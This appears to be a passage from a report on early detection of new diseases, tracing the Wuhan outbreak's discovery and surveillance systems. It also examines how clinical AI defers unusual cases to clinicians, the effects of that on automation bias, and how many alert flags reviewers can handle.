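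This was a full escalation because Zhang looked for other cases as well as treating the ones she had. A definition that required fever and failed treatment would have excluded the son, but his scan was some of the best evidence that the disease was spreading within the family. Two days later a vice president of the hospital learned that two other hospitals had similar patients and told the city and provincial authorities about the shared link to the market.

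*Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* gives 20 days as the time from the first case to the hospital's report, compared with six for the first H7N9 case in Shanghai in 2013. The 20-day figure depends on dating the first case to 8 December, which is disputed, but the report still came more than two weeks after the first hospital admissions on 10 December.

### Laboratories in Wuhan's outbreak

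Private genomics companies provided a second route to detection. On 24 December doctors at another Wuhan hospital sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old market deliveryman to Vision Medicals in Guangzhou. His pneumonia had not responded to antibiotics or anti-influenza drugs. By 27 December, the day Zhang's hospital made its report, the company had sequenced most of a new coronavirus that resembled the SARS virus, according to Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020). It telephoned the hospital instead of sending the usual written result.

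BGI, a much larger company, received a sample on 26 December and had sequenced it by the 29th. It found a previously unseen coronavirus about 80% similar to the SARS virus. One Wuhan hospital sent BGI at least 30 samples from pneumonia patients that month, and three contained the new virus. But a source at BGI told Caixin that the company had not known at the time that many people were ill, and that it took on many sequencing orders every day. Each sample was a customer's order, and it was apparently nobody's job to ask whether other laboratories had found the same thing. (Giving each flag an owner and a deadline, as discussed later, is meant to prevent this.)

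CapitalBio, a laboratory in Beijing, tested swabs from a 41-year-old patient and mistakenly reported SARS. The virus was new, and the laboratory had given it the name of its closest known relative. A sequencing expert told Caixin that the error may have come from a limited database or a failure to retest. On the evening of 30 December, several doctors, including Li Wenliang, shared the result privately to warn colleagues, and the messages spread online, where the result alarmed the public. The authorities later punished Li and others for spreading rumors. The mistaken label was still useful because people knew what SARS was and how to protect themselves.

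An employee of one genomics company said that a provincial health official ordered the company on 1 January to stop testing samples from the outbreak and destroy those it had. A national order two days later required laboratories to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them, and banned publication. NASA could re-examine its low ozone readings because it had kept the original measurements, but a laboratory that destroyed its samples could not go back and retest them. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai received a sample in early January, identified the virus by the 5th and published its genome on the 11th, 15 days after Vision Medicals telephoned the hospital.

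### ProMED and the automated systems

The outside world learned of the outbreak from a leak. On 30 December the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies soon appeared online. ProMED, a service whose human moderators publish outbreak reports, then published *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019). The moderator compared the online rumors to those that preceded news of SARS, and asked whether anyone had tested for influenza or ruled out legionnaires' disease.

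Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*, credit ProMED with detecting the outbreak on 30 December, a day before the official announcement. They found that HealthMap, which is partly automated, and PADI-web, an automated system for animal diseases, detected it on the 31st. They see this as evidence that local human experts are valuable.

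ProMED's one-day lead over the software is doubtful. Its post is timestamped 23:59 on 30 December, but it quotes Chinese articles from 31 December, including an official count of 27 cases. If the timestamp is in US Eastern time, it was 12:59 pm on the 31st in Wuhan. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) also dates the post to 31 December. Human moderators may well have been faster than the software, but probably by hours rather than a day. ProMED's clearer advantage was that its moderator recognized what was missing from the reports and asked for it.

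The company BlueDot, whose software monitors around 200 diseases, has received much of the credit for detecting the outbreak early. According to *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI*, it notified clients about a week before officials acknowledged a new coronavirus. *An Analysis of Body Language of Patients Using Artificial Intelligence* dates the alert to 31 December and calls much of the press coverage exaggerated. The two accounts are roughly compatible, because China did not announce that the cause was a new coronavirus until 9 January. BlueDot's alert came before that announcement, but Wuhan's own notice had been circulating online since the day before the alert.

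Accounts also differ on who told WHO. In mid-2020, WHO revised its chronology to say that its office in China had found the Wuhan commission's statement online on 31 December. An AFP report carried by Dawn noted that this meant China had not alerted WHO directly. WHO (2020) adds that its EIOS system, which searches online sources, picked up the ProMED report the same day. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received some on 3 January.

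Wuhan's doctors found the disease before any of these systems did. The systems relayed a local warning to the rest of the world within about a day, which is valuable, but they could do so only after someone had noticed the patients and written about them.

### EIOS

EIOS, short for Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, collects articles from tens of thousands of public websites. Software sorts them into hundreds of topics using word lists and rules in many languages, and extracts details such as places. Analysts at WHO, national health agencies and aid organizations then choose what to read. If something looks serious, WHO asks the country concerned to verify it and assesses the risk.

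In slides from May 2025, *Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence*, Fitzner (2025) gives approximate monthly figures for WHO's public health intelligence as a whole:

| Stage | Items a month | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of information retrieved | 9 million | |
| Signals scanned | 60,000 | 1 in 150 |
| Signals judged relevant | 1,000 | 1 in 60 |
| Events highlighted | 40 | 1 in 25 |
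| New events verified | 35 | 7 in 8 |

The high share in the last row suggests that WHO's staff are good at judging which reports are real by the time they highlight them. (The share is approximate because it is unclear from the slide whether all 35 verified events were among the 40 highlighted ones.) The largest cut is at the first stage, which removes 99.3% of items. Most of these are presumably duplicates or irrelevant, but if one in a million described a real outbreak that WHO had not otherwise heard about, WHO would miss about nine a month. Reading a random sample of the discarded items would help estimate the true number, though the sample would have to be very large to catch anything that rare.

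A new version of EIOS replaced the old one on 29 September 2025, with a launch event in Berlin on 13 October, according to the EIOS (2025) newsletter. WHO has described the new version as powered by AI, but its project page, *Collaboration*, planned a multilingual interface and better sharing between users for the first release and left the more advanced AI analysis to later ones. The projects include:

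- an anomaly detector that would alert users to unexpected changes, such as a shift in the usual pattern of reports
- a relevance score, trained on articles that analysts have labeled, to push irrelevant items down the list
- a recommender that learns from users' behavior which articles are interesting
- a search tool that works on meaning as well as keywords
- software that transcribes radio broadcasts, for places with little online news

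WHO's African office already uses a browser extension that highlights likely health threats in the EIOS feed.

Like the astronomers' program that learns from a user's ratings, the relevance score and the recommender could rank something truly new too low. The anomaly detector could offset this if it doesn't depend on analysts' past choices.

### What news searches find and miss

South Korea's disease control agency used EIOS to screen nearly 100,000 articles between June and October 2023. It detected 425 events, most often dengue fever and mpox. Eight appeared in EIOS an average of 20 days before official postings. The newsletter does not report how many events the search missed, or whether the agency acted differently because of the early warnings.

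Software can detect an unnamed disease because journalists describe it in other ways. Valentin and colleagues examined 275 articles about the Wuhan outbreak that the software PADI-web had collected by 26 January 2020. Searches for symptoms had found just over half of them, and searches for known animal diseases had found the rest. Many articles compared the outbreak with avian influenza or African swine fever, and 18% reported that doctors had ruled out avian influenza, which made the articles easier to find because they named a known disease. Before officials identified the virus, 29% of the terms that articles used for the disease were words such as "mystery" or "unexplained", and Valentin and colleagues suggest adding such words to the searches.

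Two studies of EPIWATCH, an Australian system that combines machine learning with human review, looked back for earlier signs of COVID-19. Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, searched in Chinese and found no report of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan before 31 December. They found 11 reports of pneumonia cases in China from October to December 2019, one fewer than in the same months of 2018. One notable report described a patient with severe unexplained pneumonia who was taken by helicopter in November from Xiangyang to Wuhan, 325 km away. Nobody has shown that this patient had COVID-19. The search also found a link, dated 26 December, to an item about a suspected new coronavirus, but the item was no longer available. Kpozehouen and colleagues suspect censorship, but the small number of patients at that point would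 also explain the lack of reports.

Chen, Kunasekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Respiratory illness of unknown cause as an early signal*, widened the search to the whole world and found 113 reports of unexplained respiratory illness in the last three months of 2019, compared with an average of about eight in the same months of the previous three years. They describe the reports as potential early signals of COVID-19.

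This interpretation is weak. Of the 113 reports, 72 came from Russia, 17 from the United States and only six from China, and the two that mentioned the Wuhan market both appeared on 31 December. Schools were the most common setting, although COVID-19 is usually mild in children. An agency that had followed these signals in December 2019 would have sent most of its investigators to Russian schools. Chen and colleagues themselves mention other explanations, including seasonal infections, missing test results and an American outbreak of lung injuries from vaping. The way EPIWATCH collected reports may also have changed. Its database held 1,518 reports of all kinds for those months of 2019, nearly three times the earlier average, and the search had found none from Russia in the three previous years.

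### Sequencing everything in a sample

With metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory doesn't have to guess which pathogen to test for. It extracts all the genetic material in a sample, turns any RNA into DNA, and reads millions of short fragments, rather than copying one stretch of one virus. Software removes the fragments, or reads, that come from the patient and compares the rest with databases of known organisms. It can also join overlapping reads into longer sequences, which are easier to identify. *A Novel Coronavirus from Patients with Pneumonia in China, 2019* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the discovery of the COVID-19 virus through unbiased sequencing of this kind.

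Many sequencing reads match nothing in the databases, mostly because scientists have sequenced only a small fraction of the world's microbes and have concentrated on those that cause disease or grow well in a laboratory. Other reads go unmatched because they are too short to identify or are artefacts, such as reading errors or two unrelated fragments joined by accident during preparation. An unmatched read therefore rarely indicates a new disease.

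Whether a read matches also depends on the software. Suppose that a new virus is 80% identical to a known one, as BGI found, that the differences fall at random, and that each read is 150 letters long. A fast program might require a run of 31 identical letters before it reports a match. The chance that a particular run of 31 letters is identical is

0.8^31 ≈ 0.001,

and only about one read in 40 would contain such a run anywhere. A slower program that starts from runs of 11 letters would find one in more than nine reads out of ten. In real viruses some regions change much less than others, so the fast program would do better than this in places. Comparing the proteins that the reads encode helps with more distant relatives, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

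Looser searches produce more chance matches, so the loosest search isn't always the best. Even a real match can be misleading, as CapitalBio's report of SARS showed, so the software should report how close a match is as well as the name of the match. A sequence that is 99.9% identical to the SARS virus is probably the SARS virus, while one that is 80% identical needs an expert to review it.

Sensitivity depends on how much of the sample the laboratory reads. If a virus accounts for a fraction f of the genetic material and the laboratory produces N reads, the chance of missing it altogether is about

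e^(−N × f).

If a virus makes up one millionth of the genetic material in a sample, a million reads would miss it 37% of the time and five million would miss it less than 1% of the time. A virus ten times scarcer would need ten times as many reads for the same chance of detection, which would raise the cost of sequencing accordingly. In practice, the laboratory would need to find more than one read from the virus, because a single read may come from another patient's sample or from the laboratory's own chemicals.

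Analysts have far too many unmatched reads to inspect them all, so they need other grounds for choosing. Sequences that partly resemble a virus known to infect people are an obvious priority, as are known pathogens in an unexpected place. A sequence that resembles nothing known is more interesting if it appears in several patients with the same illness but not in healthy people or in a blank sample processed alongside the patients' samples. A sequence that grows steadily more common in sewage or other samples collected over time deserves attention even if nobody can identify it. Once an expert takes a sequence seriously, the laboratory can design a PCR test for it and check other patients cheaply.

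The choice of samples matters too. Three of BGI's 30 or more samples contained the new virus, a high share for a virus nobody was looking for, because doctors had sent samples from patients they could not diagnose. The virus would probably have been much rarer in random samples from that month's hospital admissions.

A stricter rule would be to sequence samples only from patients in intensive care. In the 2016 pilot, 14 of the 335 patients who met the definition of unexplained pneumonia were in intensive care, so this rule would cut the work by roughly 96%, to about 4,200 samples for every 100,000 reported cases. In Wuhan, it would have selected the deliveryman, who entered intensive care on 22 December, but not the couple's son, who had no symptoms.

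## What happens when clinical AI hands unusual cases to clinicians?

Zhang Jixian recognised the outbreak in Wuhan partly because several strange lung scans reached her within a few days. In some hospitals, software now influences which scans reach which clinician. Most research on how to route cases aims to get the right diagnosis for each patient. The best-developed approach is learning to defer, in which a system learns from past cases when to leave a diagnosis to a clinician.

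### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same penalty for every withheld answer, whoever takes over the case. Learning to defer replaces that fixed penalty with the errors a real clinician would make. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all errors are equally bad and the clinician's time is free, the system should defer whenever the clinician is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the clinician's time has a cost c, measured on the same scale as errors, the system should defer when

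clinician's expected error + c < model's expected error.

Suppose the skin classifier's top answer for a photograph is eczema, with a probability of 0.80, so its expected error is 0.20. A dermatologist gets 90% of similar cases right and c is 0.05, so deferring has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. This is lower than 0.20, so the system defers. If the probability of eczema were 0.88, the classifier's expected error would be 0.12 and the system would answer.

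A system can learn this behaviour without calculating the two errors separately. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier, next to the outputs for the conditions, and train it to minimise

loss = −log P(correct condition) − m × log P(defer),

where m is 1 if the clinician diagnosed that training case correctly and 0 if not. Training therefore moves probability towards "defer" on the kinds of case that the clinician gets right. With unlimited data, our photograph would end up with 0.80/1.90 = 0.42 on eczema and 0.90/1.90 = 0.47 on "defer", so the system would defer. (This version treats the clinician's time as free.) Training the two parts together also lets a small model concentrate on the cases that the clinician finds hard.

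All of this requires a record of what the clinician decided in each training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that deferral methods generally assume these records are available, although collecting them costs money.

### Conditions that neither has seen

Data on clinicians' accuracy is most limited for rare conditions. If a dermatologist has correctly diagnosed two of three cases of a rare condition, the 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 9% to 99%. For a new condition there is no data, so the system has to estimate their accuracy from other cases.

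Better estimates would not solve the problem, because of what the rule counts. Let q be the probability that the rash is new to both the model and the dermatologist, and suppose that both always mislabel a new condition. If the rash is a known one, the model is right with probability p and the dermatologist with probability a. Their overall chances of being right are then (1 − q)p and (1 − q)a, and the system should defer only if

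(1 − q)(a − p) > c.

If a is 0.90, p is 0.80 and c is 0.05, the system should defer only when q is below 0.5. At a q of 0.9, deferring would reduce the expected error by 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for deferring. A system with these exact values would therefore label the photograph eczema instead of deferring.

A real dermatologist might do better by taking a biopsy or asking the patient about travel. But the rule gives no credit for saying "I don't know what this is", or for anything that helps later patients. An ordinary classifier has no estimate of q, so it would defer this photograph based on the dermatologist's 90%, which no longer applies. If it had been 97% confident in the wrong answer, it would have kept the case.

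### CoDoC

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC, from Google and its collaborators, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. Hospitals often can't modify a commercial diagnostic model, so CoDoC uses only the model's confidence score to decide when to defer to a clinician. To learn when to defer, it needs the score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis for each past case. It estimates how accurate the model and the clinicians were at each score, smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, and defers in the range where the clinicians did better. The smoothing helps when there are few cases, because many cutoffs can then fit the data equally well.

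The main test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without detecting fewer cancers, and cut clinicians' readings per case by 66%, from 2.1 to 0.7. In the preprint, however, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears) rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which implies a reduction in false positives nearer 20%. In an American dataset where a single radiologist reads each scan, specificity rose by 6.5 percentage points and readings fell by 53%.

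Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that had read chest X-rays for tuberculosis from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. It reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the systems but gave no improvement for the other two, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the team trained CoDoC on the test data itself and allowed it to defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores, but it still gained almost nothing. Deferral helps only if the clinicians are right in some identifiable group of cases where the model is wrong.

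CoDoC also worked on women's scans from an American screening centre that were not in the diagnostic model's training data, but only after the team had tuned CoDoC on cases from that centre. With an emerging disease, there would be no such cases to tune it on. All these results come from simulations that combined the AI's scores with decisions clinicians had already made, so no clinician knew that a model had deferred to them.

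### Deferral studies from 2025 and 2026

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* as the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real clinicians' readings, although CoDoC had already used clinicians' recorded decisions. They used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, with and without AI assistance. Because different radiologists had read different images, the team had to combine the radiologists into one average reader, so the model could not learn each radiologist's strengths.

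The classic method, which chooses between the AI and an unaided clinician, was 92.0% accurate, no better than using the AI for everything. Adding a third option, a clinician who can see the AI's advice, raised accuracy to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38% of cases.

On this dataset, the router did not need the X-ray. It scored 97.5% when given only which of 14 conditions was in question, and 94.4% when the team added features of the image. It had learned which questions suit the AI and which suit people. Such a router would treat an unusual scan the same way as an ordinary one for the same condition.

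*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tested what happens when images change after training. The study used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Two systems had learned from training data when to defer to clinicians. Five others deferred when a measure of the model's uncertainty passed a threshold. The most reliable of the five, SWAG, runs slightly different versions of the same network and measures how much their answers vary.

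A good system should become more accurate on the images it keeps as it defers more of them. SWAG did so even on images with added noise, but one of the learned systems became less accurate at every deferral rate because it had learned to defer images of glaucoma in general, including ones it would have classified correctly. Photographs from a camera absent from the training data are closer to what a hospital would meet than simulated noise or blur, but all seven systems classified them so poorly that there was no point in comparing their deferrals.

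### Breast-screening trials

The strongest evidence on routing in live use comes from mammography. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard practice of two radiologists per scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

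The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's requirement that AI-supported screening be no more than 20% worse, but does not show that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI group also had 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% less reading work. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the marks on the images.

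Risk scores still miss many cancers that appear later. In the study of AI versions, only about 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single reader.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a larger German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, in which radiologists chose whether to use AI for each scan. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, a warning prompted them to look again. The software gave no advice on the remaining scans. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. In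 204 of the 2,233 cases where the warning appeared, the radiologist accepted it and the woman was found to have cancer.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which AI software sent 1,345 cases, or 12.4%, to an additional senior reader. The readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 extra readings. They dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the software did not consider. Most of the extra readings took no longer than a routine one. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

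Extra recalls can be much more expensive than extra readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would use up more radiologist time than replacing one of the two readers with AI would save. (Alerts for sepsis and prescribing errors, which are far more numerous, come up in the next section.)

The table gives the basis on which each system routed its cases.

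| Study | What determined the routing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues (CoDoC) | Past accuracy of AI and clinicians at a given confidence score | Uncertainty |
| Sun and colleagues | Past accuracy of each option, mostly by condition | Uncertainty |
| Wundram and Baumgartner | Expected error, or uncertainty in the model's output | Uncertainty |
| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | Score for cancer risk | Risk |
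| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | Confidence that a scan was normal or suspicious | Risk and uncertainty |
| *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (GEMINI) | Suspicion of cancer above a threshold | Risk |

None of these systems routed cases based on how unusual they were. An unfamiliar scan gets extra attention only if it also looks cancerous or ambiguous, and under MASAI's rule an unfamiliar scan with a low risk score would get less attention than before.

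### How people respond to deferred cases

Simulations like CoDoC's assume that people judge a deferred case as they would without AI. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption outside medicine, on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 members of the public whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its hidden prediction was right for exactly half.

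Participants saw each photograph in one of four messaging conditions. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred, perhaps because they looked harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Participants already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers.

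The participants also struggled with the same photographs as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Individual volunteers who had labelled the whole collection earlier were about 96% accurate. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the experiment used newcomers and unusually hard photographs, but overall accuracy is clearly a poor guide to accuracy on the cases a model hands over. If the dermatologist in the worked example were right in 90% of all cases but only 70% of deferred ones, the expected loss from deferring would be 0.35 instead of 0.15, and the model should have answered.

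A later experiment found a more worrying effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat patients described in an online survey. The patients were based on real hospital cases and were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment.

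The clinicians first worked without AI. One group then saw a prediction for every condition. For the other group, the software withheld every prediction the researchers knew was wrong, plus a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The results below are for the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
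| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral undid the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians missed more treatments with deferral than with no AI, and this difference was statistically significant, though the difference in overall accuracy was not. All the clinicians in the deferral group had ticked a box confirming that, when the model deferred, it might or might not have predicted the condition. Some may still have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or the predictions that remained visible may have drawn their attention to other conditions.

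The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had. This difference suggests that training might help, but Jabbour and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

Bondi's participants benefited from knowing that the model had deferred, probably in part because they had only one question to answer about each photograph. Clinicians have to answer several about a hospital patient at once, so Jabbour's result is the better guide for clinical use. That result is especially worrying for unusual cases, because a clinician may settle for a familiar diagnosis if the software shows confident predictions for familiar conditions and nothing for the rest.

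### Over-reliance on the cases the model keeps

Clinicians also have to catch errors when the model does give an answer, and wrong advice can be very persuasive. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with AI ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

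Clinicians can come to rely on AI more as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists went from rejecting 30% of the AI's positive findings to rejecting 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

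PRAIM gives more direct evidence on the cases a model labels as safe. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged scans. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where nobody saw the tags, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Less careful reading could explain this gap, but so could chance, since the numbers are small. Radiologists also chose which scans to read with AI, so the two groups may have differed. Those who used AI recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged scans, which argues against simple inattention. MASAI is reassuring on this point because interval cancers did not increase, even though most scans had only one reader.

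Over-reliance on AI is hard to measure if the reference diagnosis is wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports over-reliance in 15.6% of readings when people's errors were counted against a dataset's original labels. The figure fell to 7.8% when the researchers instead used an independent radiologist's diagnoses and dropped 23 ambiguous images out of 50. In every remaining case of over-reliance, a person had accepted the AI's failure to spot a real abnormality. The AI made no false-positive errors on the remaining images, so this does not show that people are more easily misled by missed findings than by false ones.

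For a new disease, the reference diagnosis will usually be wrong as well. Suppose the model and the dermatologist both call a new rash eczema, and the clinic records eczema as the truth. When engineers retrain the deferral system, the case will count as a correct diagnosis by both the model and the dermatologist.

### Does deferral lead to discovery?

In all these studies, the clinician's task ended with a decision about one patient. Mammography readers decided whether to recall a woman for tests, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study chose from three treatments. No workflow included a step for collecting the deferred cases, grouping similar ones or checking whether other hospitals had any. A pathologist who sees something strange in a biopsy can still write it up, but the software doesn't send the next such biopsy to the same person.

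Clear examples of a clinical model's unusual cases leading to a finding are hard to come by. The nearest one comes from brain tumours. Methylation adds chemical marks to DNA, in a pattern that differs between types of tumour. A classifier from Heidelberg compares a tumour's pattern with those of known types. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* explains that the developers trained it on 2,801 samples and that it gives each type a score, with the scores adding up to 1. A top score of at least 0.84 counts as a match, and one below 0.3 generally counts as "no match".

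That last category gives the laboratory a small, well-defined set of unexplained cases. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* reports on 240 childhood tumours. The classifier matched 187 of them and left 13, or 5%, unclassified. Poor measurements probably don't explain the 13, because in every sample fewer than 1.5% of the individual measurements failed. But a low score can reflect ambiguity as well as novelty, and a new type of tumour could still score highly for an existing class.

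Pooled methylation patterns have led to new diagnoses. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* argues that these patterns define many tumour types more precisely than appearance under a microscope does. According to *Limitations of DNA Methylation Profiling in High-Grade Gliomas*, methylation profiling allowed the 2021 World Health Organization classification to recognise two more types. Distinguishing one of these, high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features, matters to patients because its outlook is worse than that of the tumour it resembles under the microscope but better than that of the common form of glioblastoma.

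These accounts credit the profiling method and do not report that either tumour was first found among the classifier's "no match" cases. The example therefore shows that pooling biological data from many patients can reveal a new disease, but not that the cases the classifier failed to match revealed either tumour.

Pooling matters because a single hospital sees too few patients to recognise a new tumour type. Suppose a new type accounts for one brain tumour in 1,000. A hospital that treats 50 tumours a year will see it about once every 20 years, and the clinician who saw the first case may have retired before the second. A centre that receives profiles from 100 such hospitals will see about five a year. If 5% of all tumours are unclassified, those five will be among 250, few enough for specialists to compare. Because the laboratory keeps the whole methylation profile, it can also compare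 new cases with old ones, which a hospital cannot do if it keeps only the score and the final diagnosis.

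## How many flags can reviewers handle before they miss real cases?

Systems that screen everyday images or records usually produce far more flags than the tumour centre's 250 a year. Suppose a national service screens 100,000 photographs of rashes a day, and 10 of them show a new condition. Its detector catches 80% of new conditions and wrongly flags 1% of the other photographs, so it raises 8 real flags and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, one day's flags take about 84 hours to review, which is a full day's work for ten or eleven people.

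The service could raise the threshold. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 50%, reviewers would get about 105 flags and finish in under nine hours, but the service would miss five new cases a day instead of two.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New cases flagged | 8 | 5 |
| New cases missed | 2 | 5 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 100 |
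| Precision | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Review time | 84 hours | 8.75 hours |
| Review time per new case flagged | 10.5 hours | 1.75 hours |

Finding the three extra cases at the looser threshold takes about 75 more hours of review, or 25 hours per case. That is worthwhile if the rash is contagious and probably not if it is harmless, but nobody knows which it is until someone investigates.

The looser threshold also helps only if reviewers have time to read the flags. If they picked flags at random, they would have to read about 630, which takes more than 52 hours, before they could expect to find five new cases. Starting with the highest-scoring flags avoids this problem, because the top 105 are the same at either threshold.

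Precision is low here mainly because new conditions are rare. Axelsson formalised this problem about two decades ago, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how companies screen warnings of cyberattacks.

Tests with equal numbers of real and false cases hide the problem, as Norén warned about drug reports. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 100 security alerts, half of them real. It accepted all 50 real alerts and 4 of the 50 false ones, so 93% of the alerts it accepted were real. With the same error rates, it would flag all ten new rashes along with about 8,000 ordinary ones, and only 0.1% of the rashes it flagged would be new. GPT-5 accepted none of the 80 false alerts in two test sets, but 80 alerts are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of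 almost 4%.

### Queues near full capacity

Flags don't arrive evenly through the day, so a queue can form even when reviewers have enough time on average. One reviewer who takes five minutes per flag can handle 12 an hour. If flags arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time a flag waits before review:

mean wait = load/(capacity − arrivals),

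where load is arrivals divided by capacity. With 9 arrivals an hour, the load is 0.75 and the mean wait is 0.75/3 hours, or 15 minutes. With 11.4 arrivals, the load is 0.95 and the mean wait is 0.95/0.6 hours, or about 95 minutes. Arrivals have gone up by 27% and the wait has grown more than sixfold. The average number of flags in the queue has risen from about 2 to 18.

The wait grows so quickly because a reviewer can't save spare time from a quiet hour for a busy one. At a load of 0.95, the reviewer has little spare time to clear a backlog. At 12 arrivals an hour or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as flags arrive at that rate.

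A service should therefore choose a threshold that leaves reviewers some spare capacity. Two reviewers working eight hours each can handle 192 flags a day. Keeping them at 75% of capacity allows 144 flags, which means a false-alarm rate of about 0.14% for the rash service.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) proposes a formula for setting the threshold from the number of analysts. Its model assumes that analysts stay equally accurate however many alerts they receive, and it counts unreviewed alerts as successful detections because the system acts on them automatically. Automatic action may make sense for blocking a suspicious login, but it cannot identify a strange rash, so an unread flag in an escalation queue counts as a miss.

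### A fixed threshold or a fixed number

Even a carefully chosen threshold gives an uneven workload. Suppose an update to a popular phone camera triples the rash service's false flags from 100 to 300 a day. With a fixed threshold, reviewers get 305 flags and more than 25 hours of work. If the service sends them only the 105 highest-scoring photographs each day, the work still takes under nine hours, but photographs with camera artefacts can displace those showing new conditions. If both score about equally highly, reviewers will see fewer than two of the five real cases on average.

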